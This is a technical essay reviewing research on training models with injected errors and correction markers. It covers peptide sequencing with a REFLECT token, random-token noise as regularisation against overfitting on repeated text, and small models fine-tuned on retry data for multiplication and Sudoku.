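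Practice in correcting errors might still have helped indirectly. To predict REFLECT, a model has to learn which amino acids conflict with the spectrum, and it could use that knowledge to avoid mistakes. The results at the 60% rate give this idea some support, since adding errors borrowed from later in the peptide raised whole-peptide precision by 2.5 points over random errors alone. Variation in the text between passes doesn't obviously explain this gain, because the random scheme produces more variants. Errors that resemble a swap may teach the model to rely more on the peaks that determine the order of the amino acids, which would be a benefit of well-chosen errors but not self-correction.

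### Why the model mostly repeats its answer

About two thirds of the time, the model wrote REFLECT and then the same amino acid again. In one of the paper's examples, it ended a peptide with E, wrote REFLECT, and wrote E again, which was correct. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to assess its own work and confirm a right answer, but they do not report how many of the repeated amino acids were right.

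The random scheme suggests a simpler explanation. The program draws the injected amino acid without regard to the right one, so seeing it tells the model nothing about what the right one is. Write $S$ for the spectrum, $a_{<t}$ for the amino acids so far, $a_t$ for the right one at position t, and $\tilde{a}$ for the injected one. Apart from a slight effect of peptide length, the best prediction after the marker is the same as the best prediction before it:

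$$p(a_t \mid S, a_{<t}, \tilde{a}, \text{REFLECT}) \approx p(a_t \mid S, a_{<t})$$

This works for injected errors. If the program inserts W where the spectrum indicates N, the model can ignore it and write N, which would have been its first choice anyway. But when the model makes its own error, its first choice is the mistake. A model that had learned the random scheme perfectly and always took the most probable amino acid would write the same mistake again after the marker.

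An amino acid borrowed from later in the sequence carries information, because the correct one is usually different. Training on these errors should make the model more likely to change its answer. The signal was stronger in the main maths experiment, because BACK always ruled out the cancelled quantity. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they divided the errors between their two schemes, or how use of the marker differed from one to the other.

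One of the successful corrections was an easy case. The model, which writes peptides backwards, began with R, wrote REFLECT, and replaced the R with K. Most peptides in the training data come from cutting proteins with trypsin, an enzyme that cuts after K or R, so they usually end in one of those two letters. If R is wrong, K is the obvious alternative.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could correct an error once a person had located it. They picked ten sequences in which the model had made a mistake without flagging it, inserted REFLECT by hand at the wrong amino acid, and let the model continue. It corrected two. In one of these, it had originally written RLANLYWL. With REFLECT inserted after the first L, it continued with MNFYGFL. This made the final peptide RMNFYGFL, which is correct and shares only its first and last amino acids with the original attempt.

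Because the person found the errors, the test measured only whether the model could correct them. It failed in eight of ten cases, which suggests that it often could not correct a mistake even when someone pointed it out. But ten hand-picked cases are very few, and the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test also included no comparison with a simpler method, such as deleting the wrong amino acid and making the model take its second choice, which might have corrected the same two peptides without any reflection training.

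### The validation-loss curves

The evidence for less overfitting comes mainly from a plot of validation loss during pretraining. Without injected errors, the loss falls and then starts to rise, the usual sign of memorisation, whereas it falls more steadily with injected errors, especially at error rates of 90% and 99%. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that the changing errors keep the model from memorising a fixed link between a spectrum and its sequence.

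The explanation is plausible for such repetitive data, and *Curriculum Learning for Biological Sequence Prediction* (2025) describes a similar problem on the same task. PrimeNovo, a model that writes all the amino acids of a peptide at once, often had unstable validation accuracy even when its training loss fell smoothly. The paper attributes this to memorisation. Showing the decoder part of the right answer, and hiding more of it as training progressed, made validation accuracy much smoother. This method uses no injected errors or correction marker, so overfitting on this task can evidently be reduced without teaching correction. The method may not carry over directly to a model that writes one amino acid at a time.

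There is also some evidence that such models rely on patterns from their training data. Yilmaz and colleagues tested Casanovo on peptides from breast cancer cells that had been cut by the cells' own machinery rather than by trypsin. Only about 2% of the peptides identified by database search ended in K or R, but nearly 13% of Casanovo's most confident predictions did. Injected errors could weaken this reliance by making the preceding amino acids less reliable, so that the model has to use the spectrum more. It is unclear how much this would help. *MemNovo* (2026), a method that makes an existing model refer back to the spectrum, raised whole-peptide recall in seven of nine species, but mostly by less than half a point.

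The plot does not give the unit of its step axis, so it is impossible to tell how many passes the clean model had made through the data before its loss began to rise. Zhang and colleagues write that this happens after 100 steps. If these were training steps, they would cover 160,000 spectra at the batch size of 1,600, about half a percent of the data, and the model would have had little chance to memorise anything. The axis probably counts something else, perhaps rounds of validation.

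The paper also doesn't specify whether the validation sequences were clean. If they were, the comparison is fair, and if anything puts the models trained with errors at a slight disadvantage, because they assign some probability to a marker that never appears. If the validation sequences contained injected errors, the standard model would have to predict a marker it had never seen. Training would keep lowering the probability it assigns to that marker, and its loss could rise for this reason alone. Clean validation text seems more likely, because the standard model has no use for the marker, but the whole interpretation of the curve depends on whether the text was clean.

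Yilmaz and colleagues validated on about a million held-out spectra of peptides that did not occur in the training set, but in their CrossNovo paper, Zhang and colleagues used the nine-species data for both validation and the final comparison. If they did the same for reflection pretraining, the validation curves and the precision scores are not independent evidence, and choosing settings based on the curves could have favoured those that do well on the benchmark.

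Lower validation loss does not guarantee more right answers, either. Loss can rise because a model becomes too confident in its mistakes, even if the number of mistakes stays the same. At the 99% rate, validation loss still looked good, but whole-peptide precision fell back to the level of the 60% model. This may be because clean sequences had become so rare that the model assigned a high probability to an error in almost every peptide. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the 99% model used the marker, which would help test this explanation.

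### The comparisons that are missing

Repairs explain so little of the gain that regularisation is the obvious alternative explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately. Every altered sequence in their experiment contains an error, a marker and the right amino acid. They could have put wrong amino acids in the context and kept the targets clean, as Chen and colleagues did with ordinary text. If precision had risen as much without any marker, the correction would have been unnecessary. They could also have injected each error once and kept it for all 30 passes. If the anti-memorisation explanation is right, most of the benefit should then disappear, because that explanation depends on the errors changing.

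They also did not compare injection with standard regularisation, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, or weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Casanovo seems to use very little of either. An example run on its *File formats* documentation page sets dropout to zero and weight decay to 0.00001, the same weight decay that Yilmaz and colleagues report. Zhang and colleagues say their training settings follow earlier work. If their clean model had equally little regularisation, almost any method that makes memorisation harder might have improved it, and injected errors may have no special advantage. Researchers can also add noise to the spectrum instead of the sequence, as *GyroNovo* (2026) does, basing the noise on the errors the decoder makes during training.

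Stopping the clean model's training earlier might have produced part of the gain without any injected errors. Yilmaz and colleagues trained Casanovo for a single pass and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Zhang and colleagues trained for 30 passes and do not say which version of each model they tested. If they tested the clean model from the end of training, after its validation loss had risen, some of the 7.8 points would reflect overfitting that early stopping ordinarily prevents.

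The clean model may be an existing version of Casanovo rather than one trained for the paper. Its scores match, apart from rounding, those the paper lists for Casanovo in its comparison with other systems, and the paper does not say whether Casanovo was retrained. If it was not, the clean and altered runs may differ in the number of passes, the batch size and other settings as well as in the injected errors. The 60%, 90% and 99% runs can be compared without this problem, but their scores differ by little more than a point.

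## The view that injected noise works by preventing memorisation

The protein models improved even though they rarely corrected anything, which suggests that the changing errors helped in some other way. One test is to corrupt the tokens a model reads but leave its targets clean, so that it sees errors without corrections. If the model still predicts new text better, the likely reason is regularisation, because it had no chance to learn to write corrections.

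Injected noise does work by preventing memorisation when training text is scarce. In several studies from 2026, models trained on the same text many times reached a lower validation loss with noise than without it. When the text is not repeated, the same kind of noise makes models slightly worse.

### Earlier results on noisy inputs

The idea is much older than large language models. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks whose inputs are numbers. A program adds a small random amount to each input and draws a new amount whenever the same example comes round again. This blurs each training point, so the network can't fit it exactly. Bishop showed that, for small noise and a squared-error loss, the best network is the same as if the inputs were clean and the loss contained an extra penalty:

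$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\Big\langle \sum_{k,i}\Big(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 \Big\rangle$$

Here $E$ is the ordinary error, $\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. Each derivative measures how much output $k$ changes when input $i$ changes slightly. A network whose output bends sharply to pass through every training point has large derivatives and therefore a large penalty.

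A word can't change by a small amount, so text needs a different analysis. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, replaced words in the context at random with probability $\gamma$, choosing the replacements according to how often each word occurs. They drew new noise on every pass. For a model that looks only at the previous word, they derived the prediction

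$$p_\gamma(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\,p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) + \gamma\,p(x_t)$$

This is a mixture of what follows the previous word and what is common in the text overall. Older language models, which predicted from counts of short word sequences, used the same mixture, called interpolation smoothing. Without it, raw counts would give zero probability to any word pair missing from the training text.

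Xie and colleagues tested the idea on recurrent networks, then the standard design, with less than a million words of training text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better. Their larger model scored 77.5 on the test set with dropout alone, 76.1 with random words in the context, and 75.5 with blanks in place of words. A more elaborate scheme, which also changed some of the targets, reached 73.4. Noise also helped on word pairs that never occurred in the training text, where smoothing ought to help. Random words lowered perplexity on these pairs from 2,881 to 2,612, even though the models compared were almost equally good overall.

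*Induced Model Matching* (2024) objects that adding noise to the context alone is equivalent to classical smoothing only in certain cases, such as when the noise rate is constant and replacements are drawn in proportion to word frequency. Recent studies draw replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so the effect differs from word to word.

### How corrupted contexts pull predictions towards the average

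Suppose a model predicts the next token from the previous one alone. With probability $a$, a program replaces that previous token with one drawn evenly from a vocabulary of $V$ words. The model reads the token $v$, which makes up a share $p(v)$ of the original text. There are two ways this can have come about. Either the text contained $v$ and the program left it alone, which has probability $(1-a)\,p(v)$, or the program drew $v$ as a replacement, which has probability $a/V$. The probability that $v$ is genuine is therefore

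$$w(v) = \frac{(1-a)\,p(v)}{(1-a)\,p(v) + a/V}$$

If $v$ is genuine, the model should use the true conditional distribution $P(\cdot \mid v)$, which describes what follows $v$ in real text. If it is a replacement, it carries no information about the token that stood there before, and the model can do no better than the corpus average, $\pi$. Since it doesn't know which case it is in, its best prediction is a mixture:

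$$Q(\cdot \mid v) = w(v)\,P(\cdot \mid v) + \big(1-w(v)\big)\,\pi$$

*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives this result for any distribution of replacements. Drawing the replacements by word frequency changes $a/V$ to $a\,p(v)$ and makes the weight $1-a$ for every word, as Xie and colleagues found.

Take a replacement rate of 0.2 and a vocabulary of 100 words. For a word that makes up 1% of the text, the weight is

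$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2/100} = \frac{0.008}{0.010} = 0.8$$

For a word that makes up 0.1% of the clean text, the probability that an appearance in the noisy text is genuine is 0.0008/0.0028, or about 0.29. The word is so rare that most of its appearances there are replacements. After reading it, the model relies mainly on the corpus average, even on clean test text, where the word is always genuine.

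This is useful when data are scarce, because a single example is a poor reason to be certain about what comes next. Suppose the rare word occurs once in the training text, followed by "river". A model that has memorised the pair gives "river" a probability close to 1 and everything else almost nothing, so its loss is very large whenever new text continues differently. With the weight of 0.29, if "river" and "road" each make up 2% of the corpus, the model gives "river" a probability of about 0.30 and "road" about 0.014. Its loss is about 1.2 if the next word is "river" and 4.2 if it is "road". It does worse than the memorising model when new text repeats the pair, but it avoids the very large losses when the text continues differently.

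With plenty of data, the model has trained on thousands of examples of the rare word and can predict what follows it, so pulling its predictions towards the average only makes them worse. The harm is greatest where the next word is nearly certain, as in Xie and colleagues' example of "Humpty", a rare word almost always followed by "Dumpty".

The noise reduces variance, the error that comes from which examples happen to be in the sample, and adds bias, the error that remains however large the sample is. Shin and Kim infer that the bias should lower accuracy from the start, while the reduced variance should help only once the model has begun to overfit.

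The formula describes a very simple model. A real language model reads many tokens, so if it gives little weight to one, it can rely on the others instead of the corpus average. It can also recognise some kinds of noise. A mask is a special token that never occurs in ordinary text, so when masking is the only noise, every ordinary word the model reads is genuine and has a weight of 1. Masking can still regularise the model by leaving it fewer tokens to predict from, but not by pulling its predictions towards the corpus average.

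### Which kinds of noise help when text repeats

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of altering repeated text. They trained models with 150 million parameters for at least 100 passes over 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for models of that size. The table gives the lowest validation loss each model reached and the pass on which it did so.

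| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 5% random tokens | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% random tokens | 3.865 | 44 |
| 15% masked tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% masked tokens | 3.923 | 40 |
| Half of the sequences reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| Target up to five tokens ahead, usually the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| 5% random tokens, reversal and more distant targets | 3.805 | 68 |

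The drop in loss from 4.015 to 3.841 lowers perplexity from about 55 to 47. Average accuracy on five benchmarks also rose, from 41.0% to 42.5%, though Chen and colleagues consider benchmark scores noisy for such a small model.

Reversed sequences and more distant targets contain no wrong tokens, yet they gave 60% and 83% of the improvement that random tokens gave. Much of the benefit of random tokens therefore seems to come from giving the model a different prediction problem on each pass.

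Some changes worked badly, however. Moving the middle of a passage to its end, a common way to train models to fill gaps, gave a lowest loss of 3.947, but the loss then climbed steeply and exceeded the unaltered model's by pass 40. Changes could also interfere with each other. Combining 15% random tokens with more distant targets gave a loss of 3.995, much worse than either change alone. Chen and colleagues explain that predicting further ahead depends on the local context, which the noise damages. Cutting the noise to 5% and adding reversal produced the best result in the table.

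The unaltered model may have been a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, and this standard regulariser can improve a model substantially by itself. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. For a model with 257 million parameters, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.6 and tuning the learning rate and number of passes lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Adding a second loss, computed on a copy of the text with up to half of the tokens masked, lowered the original loss only slightly further, to 3.40.

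Masking helped somewhat more in larger models. It lowered the loss by an average of 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion (from 3.347 to 3.317). Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens of text, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. They also report that masking raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, but this gain is less impressive than it looks because guessing would be expected to score 50%.

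Papers on diffusion language models have a similar disagreement over baselines. These models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, so they are trained on a different corrupted version of the text on each pass and overfit much later than ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes this mainly to the hidden tokens and reports that ordinary models can match it with dropout and weight decay. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that noise helped ordinary models but didn't close the gap. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that ordinary models still overfitted over 100 passes with masked tokens and dropout, and came close to diffusion models only when trained on many different token orders.

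Xu and colleagues' results suggest that weak regularisation explains much of the gap. With the usual weight decay, their diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The comparison is slightly unfair to diffusion because its reported loss is an upper bound, but its large advantage disappeared.

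### When noise begins to pay

Shin and Kim looked for the point in training at which noise helps more than it harms. In October 2026 they reported results for models with 336 million parameters, trained from scratch on small collections of text. Most collections had 7.4 million tokens, and the models made about 22 passes through them. In the noisy runs, they replaced 15% of the input tokens with tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of about 64,000 and left the targets unchanged.

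To find the number of passes at which noise neither helps nor harms, they trained separate models for two to eight passes over Korean and Japanese web text, fitting the learning-rate schedule to each length. The table shows the reduction in the best validation loss from adding noise, so a negative figure means the loss rose.

| Passes | Korean web text | Japanese web text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
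| 4 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 6 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| 8 | +0.17 | +0.10 |

Noise hurt the model at two passes over the training data, made little difference at four, and helped at eight. The Korean runs varied so much that only the Japanese gain at eight passes is statistically significant. But when Shin and Kim compared each kind of training at its best length, the model trained with noise had the lower loss in all three repetitions in both languages.

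The clean models in these runs reached their lowest loss after about four passes, and noise began to help at about that point, but four passes is not a general threshold. Chen and colleagues used a smaller model and ten times as much text, and their clean model kept improving until pass 16. Noise will probably take longer to help when a model overfits later. The protein models were trained for 30 passes over their data, and their validation-loss curves are at least consistent with this pattern.

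The full runs of about 22 passes covered ten collections, which Shin and Kim call corpora:

| Corpus | Lowest loss, clean to noisy | Change in final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Korean web text | 4.91 to 4.85 | −0.93 |
| Japanese web text | 4.70 to 4.61 | −1.14 |
| Korean speech transcripts | 3.37 to 3.31 | −0.93 |
| Source code | 1.86 to 1.92 | −0.24 |
| Chess moves | 0.84 to 0.81 | −0.29 |
| System logs | 0.93 to 0.91 | −0.07 |
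| Road-accident records | 0.17 to 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Database definitions with queries | 1.44 to 1.38 | −0.04 |
| Database definitions only | 2.40 to 2.27 | −0.05 |
| Census records | 0.26 to 0.32 | +0.06 |

Noise lowered the final loss on nine of the ten corpora, although the changes for the two database corpora are within the variation between runs. Some of the improvements in the last column are large, but stopping early can help far more. On Korean web text, noise lowered the final loss from 7.38 to 6.45, whereas the clean model had been at 4.91 before it began to overfit. When training stops at the best point, the gains from noise are mostly below 0.1, as the middle column shows.

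The final loss may still matter, because the model with the lowest validation loss may not be the most useful one. Ni and colleagues found that a rising validation loss doesn't always mean worse accuracy on benchmarks, partly because overconfidence can inflate the loss. Shin and Kim measured only loss, so their results don't show whether the noisy models were better at any task.

Other ways of reducing overfitting did not make the noise redundant in these experiments. Lowering the learning rate over the run reduced the late rise in loss by only 7% to 12%. With weight decay at 0.5, noise still removed 46% of the remaining rise on Korean web text and 39% on code. But 0.5 is well below the values Xu and colleagues found best for models of this size, so noise might help a fully tuned model less.

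The two studies also disagree on whether noise helps larger models more. Xu and colleagues found that masking did. Shin and Kim found that random tokens removed 53% of the late rise on Korean web text in a model with 134 million parameters, but only 35% in the larger one. The disagreement could come from the different kinds of noise or from weight decay, which Xu and colleagues tuned separately for each model size.

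The best amount of noise depends on when training stops. On Korean web text, the final loss kept improving as noise increased to 50%, the highest rate tested. The lowest loss reached during training improved most with 10% noise, by 0.09, and got worse with 50%.

The census records are the clearest failure, and noise harmed them at both model sizes. They consist of program-generated text so repetitive that the compression program gzip reduces it to about 5% of its size. Shin and Kim measured 64 corpora that were not program-generated, and none shrank below 9%. They expected from the formula that noise would harm very predictable text, because the pull towards the average does the most damage there. However, the system logs and road-accident records are nearly as repetitive, and noise didn't harm them. One harmed corpus is not enough to establish how repetitive text must be before noise harms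 it.

The chess results show another limit of the formula. In chess, 99.7% of the random tokens never occur in normal text, so the model could identify them as noise and had almost no reason to discount genuine moves. The formula therefore predicted a pull close to zero, but noise still removed about a quarter of the late rise in loss. In such a narrow corpus, random tokens probably work much as masks do.

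### Does noise really prevent memorisation?

On ordinary text, nobody knows the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach, so it is hard to say which part of the loss comes from overfitting. Shin and Kim therefore also used an artificial source with 1,024 symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For this source they could calculate the entropy rate, $H$, the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve on new text. They split the final loss into four parts:

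$$L_{\text{final}} = H + (L_{\text{abundant}} - H) + (L_{\text{min}} - L_{\text{abundant}}) + (L_{\text{final}} - L_{\text{min}})$$

The first bracket is the error left after training on abundant data, here 140 million symbols with little repetition. The second is the extra error at the best point of a run on only 2 million symbols. The third is the rise in loss after that point, over a run of about 65 passes.

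| Source | Training | Error with abundant data | Extra error from scarcity | Rise after the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very predictable, H = 1.65 | Clean | 0.040 | 0.102 | 2.29 |
| | Noisy | 0.081 | 0.177 | 2.41 |
| Less predictable, H = 5.02 | Clean | 0.066 | 0.212 | 4.78 |
| | Noisy | 0.120 | 0.157 | 2.02 |
| Nearly random, H = 6.81 | Clean | 0.072 | 0.057 | 5.39 |
| | Noisy | 0.095 | 0.033 | 2.05 |

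With abundant data, noise raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 on all three sources, because it added bias without any benefit. With scarce data, it reduced the late rise in loss by about 60% on the two less predictable sources but left the lowest loss unchanged. On the very predictable source, it did harm throughout. On real text, noise did improve the lowest loss a little, perhaps because the model could identify more of the random tokens there and so discounted genuine ones less.

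These results support the regularisation view, but "preventing memorisation" is an inaccurate description. Shin and Kim gave their models at least 1,024 tokens from the training data and checked whether they could reproduce the next 50 exactly. On the very predictable source, the success rate rose from 69% after clean training to 90% after noisy training. On the other two sources, it rose from 55% to 79% and from 40% to 56%. The noisy models also had the same or lower loss on clean training text.

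So the models memorised at least as much with noise, but the memorising did less damage to their predictions on new text. A model that has to continue a passage from many damaged versions may learn to recognise it from fewer clues, and when new text lacks those clues, the model can rely on more general patterns. This would explain both results, but Shin and Kim did not test it.

### Wrong tokens as context and as targets

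In ordinary training, each token is first a target the model learns to predict and then context for predicting what follows. A wrong token can therefore do harm in either role or both. Yuan, Lin and colleagues separated the two roles in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (September 2026) by replacing about 10% of the tokens and putting the same wrong tokens only in the targets, only in the context, or in both.

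They also compared two kinds of wrong token, random and plausible. Random tokens were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. For plausible tokens, a small language model ranked the possible next words based on the preceding text, and a program picked one ranked between 10th and 50th. The main model was a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on 9 billion tokens of web text. Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and with existing Qwen3 models that they trained further.

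Both kinds of noise raised the loss on clean text. Random tokens raised it by 0.06 to 0.09 more than plausible ones when used as targets, but plausible tokens raised it by 0.04 to 0.07 more when used as context. The longest SmolLM2 run, on 10 billion tokens, and the Qwen3 runs never repeated any text. Corrupted context with clean targets therefore made models worse on fresh data, which agrees with Shin and Kim's results on abundant data.

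The weight formula helps explain why plausible tokens are worse as context. For a model that reads the whole preceding text, $p(v)$ becomes the probability of $v$ at that point, and $a/V$ becomes the probability that the program inserts $v$ there. Consider a word with a probability of 0.5%, and a replacement rate of 10%. If the program draws from about 50,000 tokens, the chance that it inserts this particular word is tiny, and the weight stays above 0.999. If it draws evenly from about 28 plausible candidates, roughly the number available in the SmolLM2 runs, the weight becomes

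$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.005}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1/28} \approx 0.56$$

The model learns to distrust a perfectly ordinary word, because in its training data nearly half of such words were wrong.

Yuan and colleagues then varied how well the wrong token matched the text on either side. A wrong token that matched the preceding text better was less harmful as a target in every case. As context, a better match helped slightly if the token also suited the text that followed, and did harm if the token clashed with it. Longer passages behaved similarly, with fluent mistakes doing more harm than obvious ones. When a model wrote 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, its passage raised the loss on the next human token by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on how the tokens were chosen. Random tokens in the same place raised it by 6.4.

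They also tested two remedies for plausible errors, using the exact positions of the wrong tokens. Loss masking undid none of the damage, since the wrong tokens were still in the model's context. Labelling each wrong token, so that later predictions could take it into account, undid about 40% of the damage. Placing the same labels at random positions had no benefit.

This is relevant to retry data, because a correction marker also identifies which part of the text is unreliable. It suggests that the marker helps on fresh data in ways other than teaching the model to revise. The comparison is loose, though, since these were single words in web text, and wrong reasoning steps used as targets may behave differently.

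### Models may still learn to notice errors

A lower loss after noisy training shows that a model can improve without learning to write corrections, but the model may still have learned something about errors. The weight in the formula is the probability that a token is genuine, and a model that estimates it well has learned a form of error detection. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why random tokens worked better than masks. A mask is an obvious gap, whereas the model has to work out from the context that a random token is wrong.

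Shin and Kim's very predictable source provides some indirect evidence of this. They calculate that the formula gives genuine symbols an average weight of about 0.86. A model that followed it would lower the probability of the right next symbol by about 14%, which would raise the loss by roughly 0.15. With abundant data, noise raised it by only 0.04 to 0.05.

The formula uses only the previous symbol, but the model could read further back. In this source, earlier symbols don't help predict the next one if the previous symbol is genuine. They mainly help the model check whether it is genuine, since a random symbol rarely fits what came before. The model probably learned to make that check, although nobody trained it to mark or repair anything.

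Such a model might even correct errors without mentioning them. In the earlier sum, it would read 65 but carry on from 75. The results of Xu and colleagues are compatible with this kind of correction, as masking helped most after rare names, broken words and messy web text. But a model that relies less on memorised details would probably also do better after such text.

Validation loss on clean text can't show whether injected noise teaches a model to correct itself or only regularises it. A better test would compare a model trained on clean text with one trained on noisy text, where both have the same validation loss. Each model would be given a text containing some of its own mistakes and scored on how well it predicts the correct continuation. If the model trained on noisy text did better, the noise would have done more than make its predictions generally more cautious. If the two did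 equally well, regularisation would be enough to explain the lower loss.

Whatever such a test found, regularisation is an even weaker explanation for the school maths experiments, because the problems were always new. Noise without corrections tends to lower accuracy slightly when the training data is fresh, so the retry data, which raised accuracy, must have taught the models something that random noise does not.

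## The view that models correct only the injected errors

Injected errors will often resemble a model's own errors much less closely than they did in the school maths experiments. Wu and colleagues tried to make their injected errors realistic, but their models still corrected them far more often than real errors.

### How one mistake leads to others

The case for practising on errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, such as a human driver. Experts make few mistakes, so their data contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares how fast mistakes add up with and without training in such situations.

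Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in any situation that the expert would have reached. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$ and spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le T^2\epsilon$$

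With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 5 wrong steps. Ross and colleagues give $T^2\epsilon$ as the general upper bound on the extra cost and note that, for some tasks, the cost does grow with the square of the length.

If the learner has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the limit on the extra cost falls to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the same numbers give a limit of 0.1 wrong steps instead of 5.

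The size of $u$ depends on whether the model can recover from a mistake. If it cannot take back a wrong step, one mistake can make every later step wrong, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. A correction marker can limit the effect of a mistake to a few extra tokens, provided the model uses it at the right moment.

Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, which trains a learner on the situations its own actions lead to. The learner acts, and an expert says what to do in each recorded situation. These answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. Error injection is a substitute that takes less work, because a program generates mistakes in advance, based on a guess about which ones the learner will make.

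### What the driving model practised on

Wu and colleagues took the idea from a self-driving system that Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. Recordings of human drivers show the road only from where the human drove. A simulator can redraw the scene from elsewhere in the lane, so the model can practise steering back.

A model trained only to imitate recordings passed 5 of 24 simulated tests of whether a car that starts slightly out of position in its lane settles into a good position. Models trained in either of two simulators passed all 24. The imitation-only model was still the best of the three at predicting human drivers' paths in held-out recordings, but that measure, like validation loss on clean text, is a poor guide to recovery.

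Goff and colleagues' method was closer to DAgger than to random shifts of the camera position, which is how Wu and colleagues describe it. The model steered the simulated car, so it trained on the offsets that its own steering produced and on simulated disturbances such as wind and delayed steering. A second model, which was given the human driver's position a few seconds later, supplied the right action at each moment. The driving results are therefore good evidence for training on a model's own errors, but weaker evidence for injecting random ones.

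Driving errors are also easier to notice than arithmetic errors. The road looks different from a car that is too far to the left, whereas a wrong digit in a sum looks like any other digit. The remedy for the car's drift is also the same whatever caused it.

### Three small models trained on injected errors

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues reported experiments with three small open models: Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). They chose two tasks for which a program can write correct solutions and check each step: multiplying two random four-digit numbers, and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles in which each move had to fill a cell that could take only one number.

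For each model and task, one version was fine-tuned on clean solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. The errors were inserted at random places as retry data, with the wrong step masked.

To choose realistic errors for multiplication, the researchers studied the mistakes of models trained on clean solutions. In half of the altered additions, their program added or dropped a carry, so that 9872 + 86380, for example, came out as 106252 instead of 96252. In the rest, it changed one or two digits or added a random amount. They tuned how often each error appeared to maximize the accuracy of Gemma 2, a model not used in the main experiment. Half of the Sudoku errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that could still take several numbers. Invalid moves alone did not teach the models to correct errors.

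On 1,000 test problems, training on errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 points in every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points in Qwen and Llama but did not rise in Gemma.

The multiplication test left little room for a large gain. Qwen already solved 92% of the problems after clean training, so it could gain at most 8 percentage points. Llama solved only 2%, and a model that fails so often probably makes too many mistakes for an occasional correction to make the final answer right.

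### The drop from injected errors to real ones

Wu and colleagues then measured correction directly. They cut off a solution just after its first wrong step and let the model trained on errors continue. They counted a detection if the next line was the correction marker, and a correction if the line after that was right. The wrong steps came either from the injection program or from the version of the model trained on clean solutions.

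| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Detection | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Detection | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Detection | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Both rates also fell sharply for every other combination of model and task. Detection remained fairly good only for Qwen on multiplication, and even there Qwen corrected less than half of the real errors.

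A version of the model trained without injected errors made these mistakes, so they are not strictly the tested model's own. The two versions will often make the same mistakes, but where they differ, the tested model can work out the right answer and notice that the text doesn't match it. Its success with its own errors could therefore be lower than the table shows. On the other hand, the test doesn't count corrections that come a few lines late.

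The correction rates explain only some of the accuracy results. If Qwen fixes 40% of the errors in the 8% of multiplications it would otherwise get wrong, its accuracy should rise by about 3 points, which fits the small gain. In Sudoku, it detected only 8% of real errors. Even if every solution had contained an error and every detection had led to a right answer, immediate corrections would have added only 8 points. The gain was about 10 points, so something else probably contributed. Training on errors may have made the first mistakes rarer, or the model may have corrected some of them later.

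### Repeating the mistake it has just flagged

In some failures, the model writes a wrong step, then "Ah! I made a mistake", and then the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the multiplications it failed to correct. Their figures for Qwen don't support their claim that a model which flags an error without fixing it almost always repeats it. Out of 100 real errors, Qwen flagged 78 and corrected 40, which leaves 38 flagged but still wrong. It failed to correct 60 in total, and 25% of those is 15, so repeats make up less than half of the 38.

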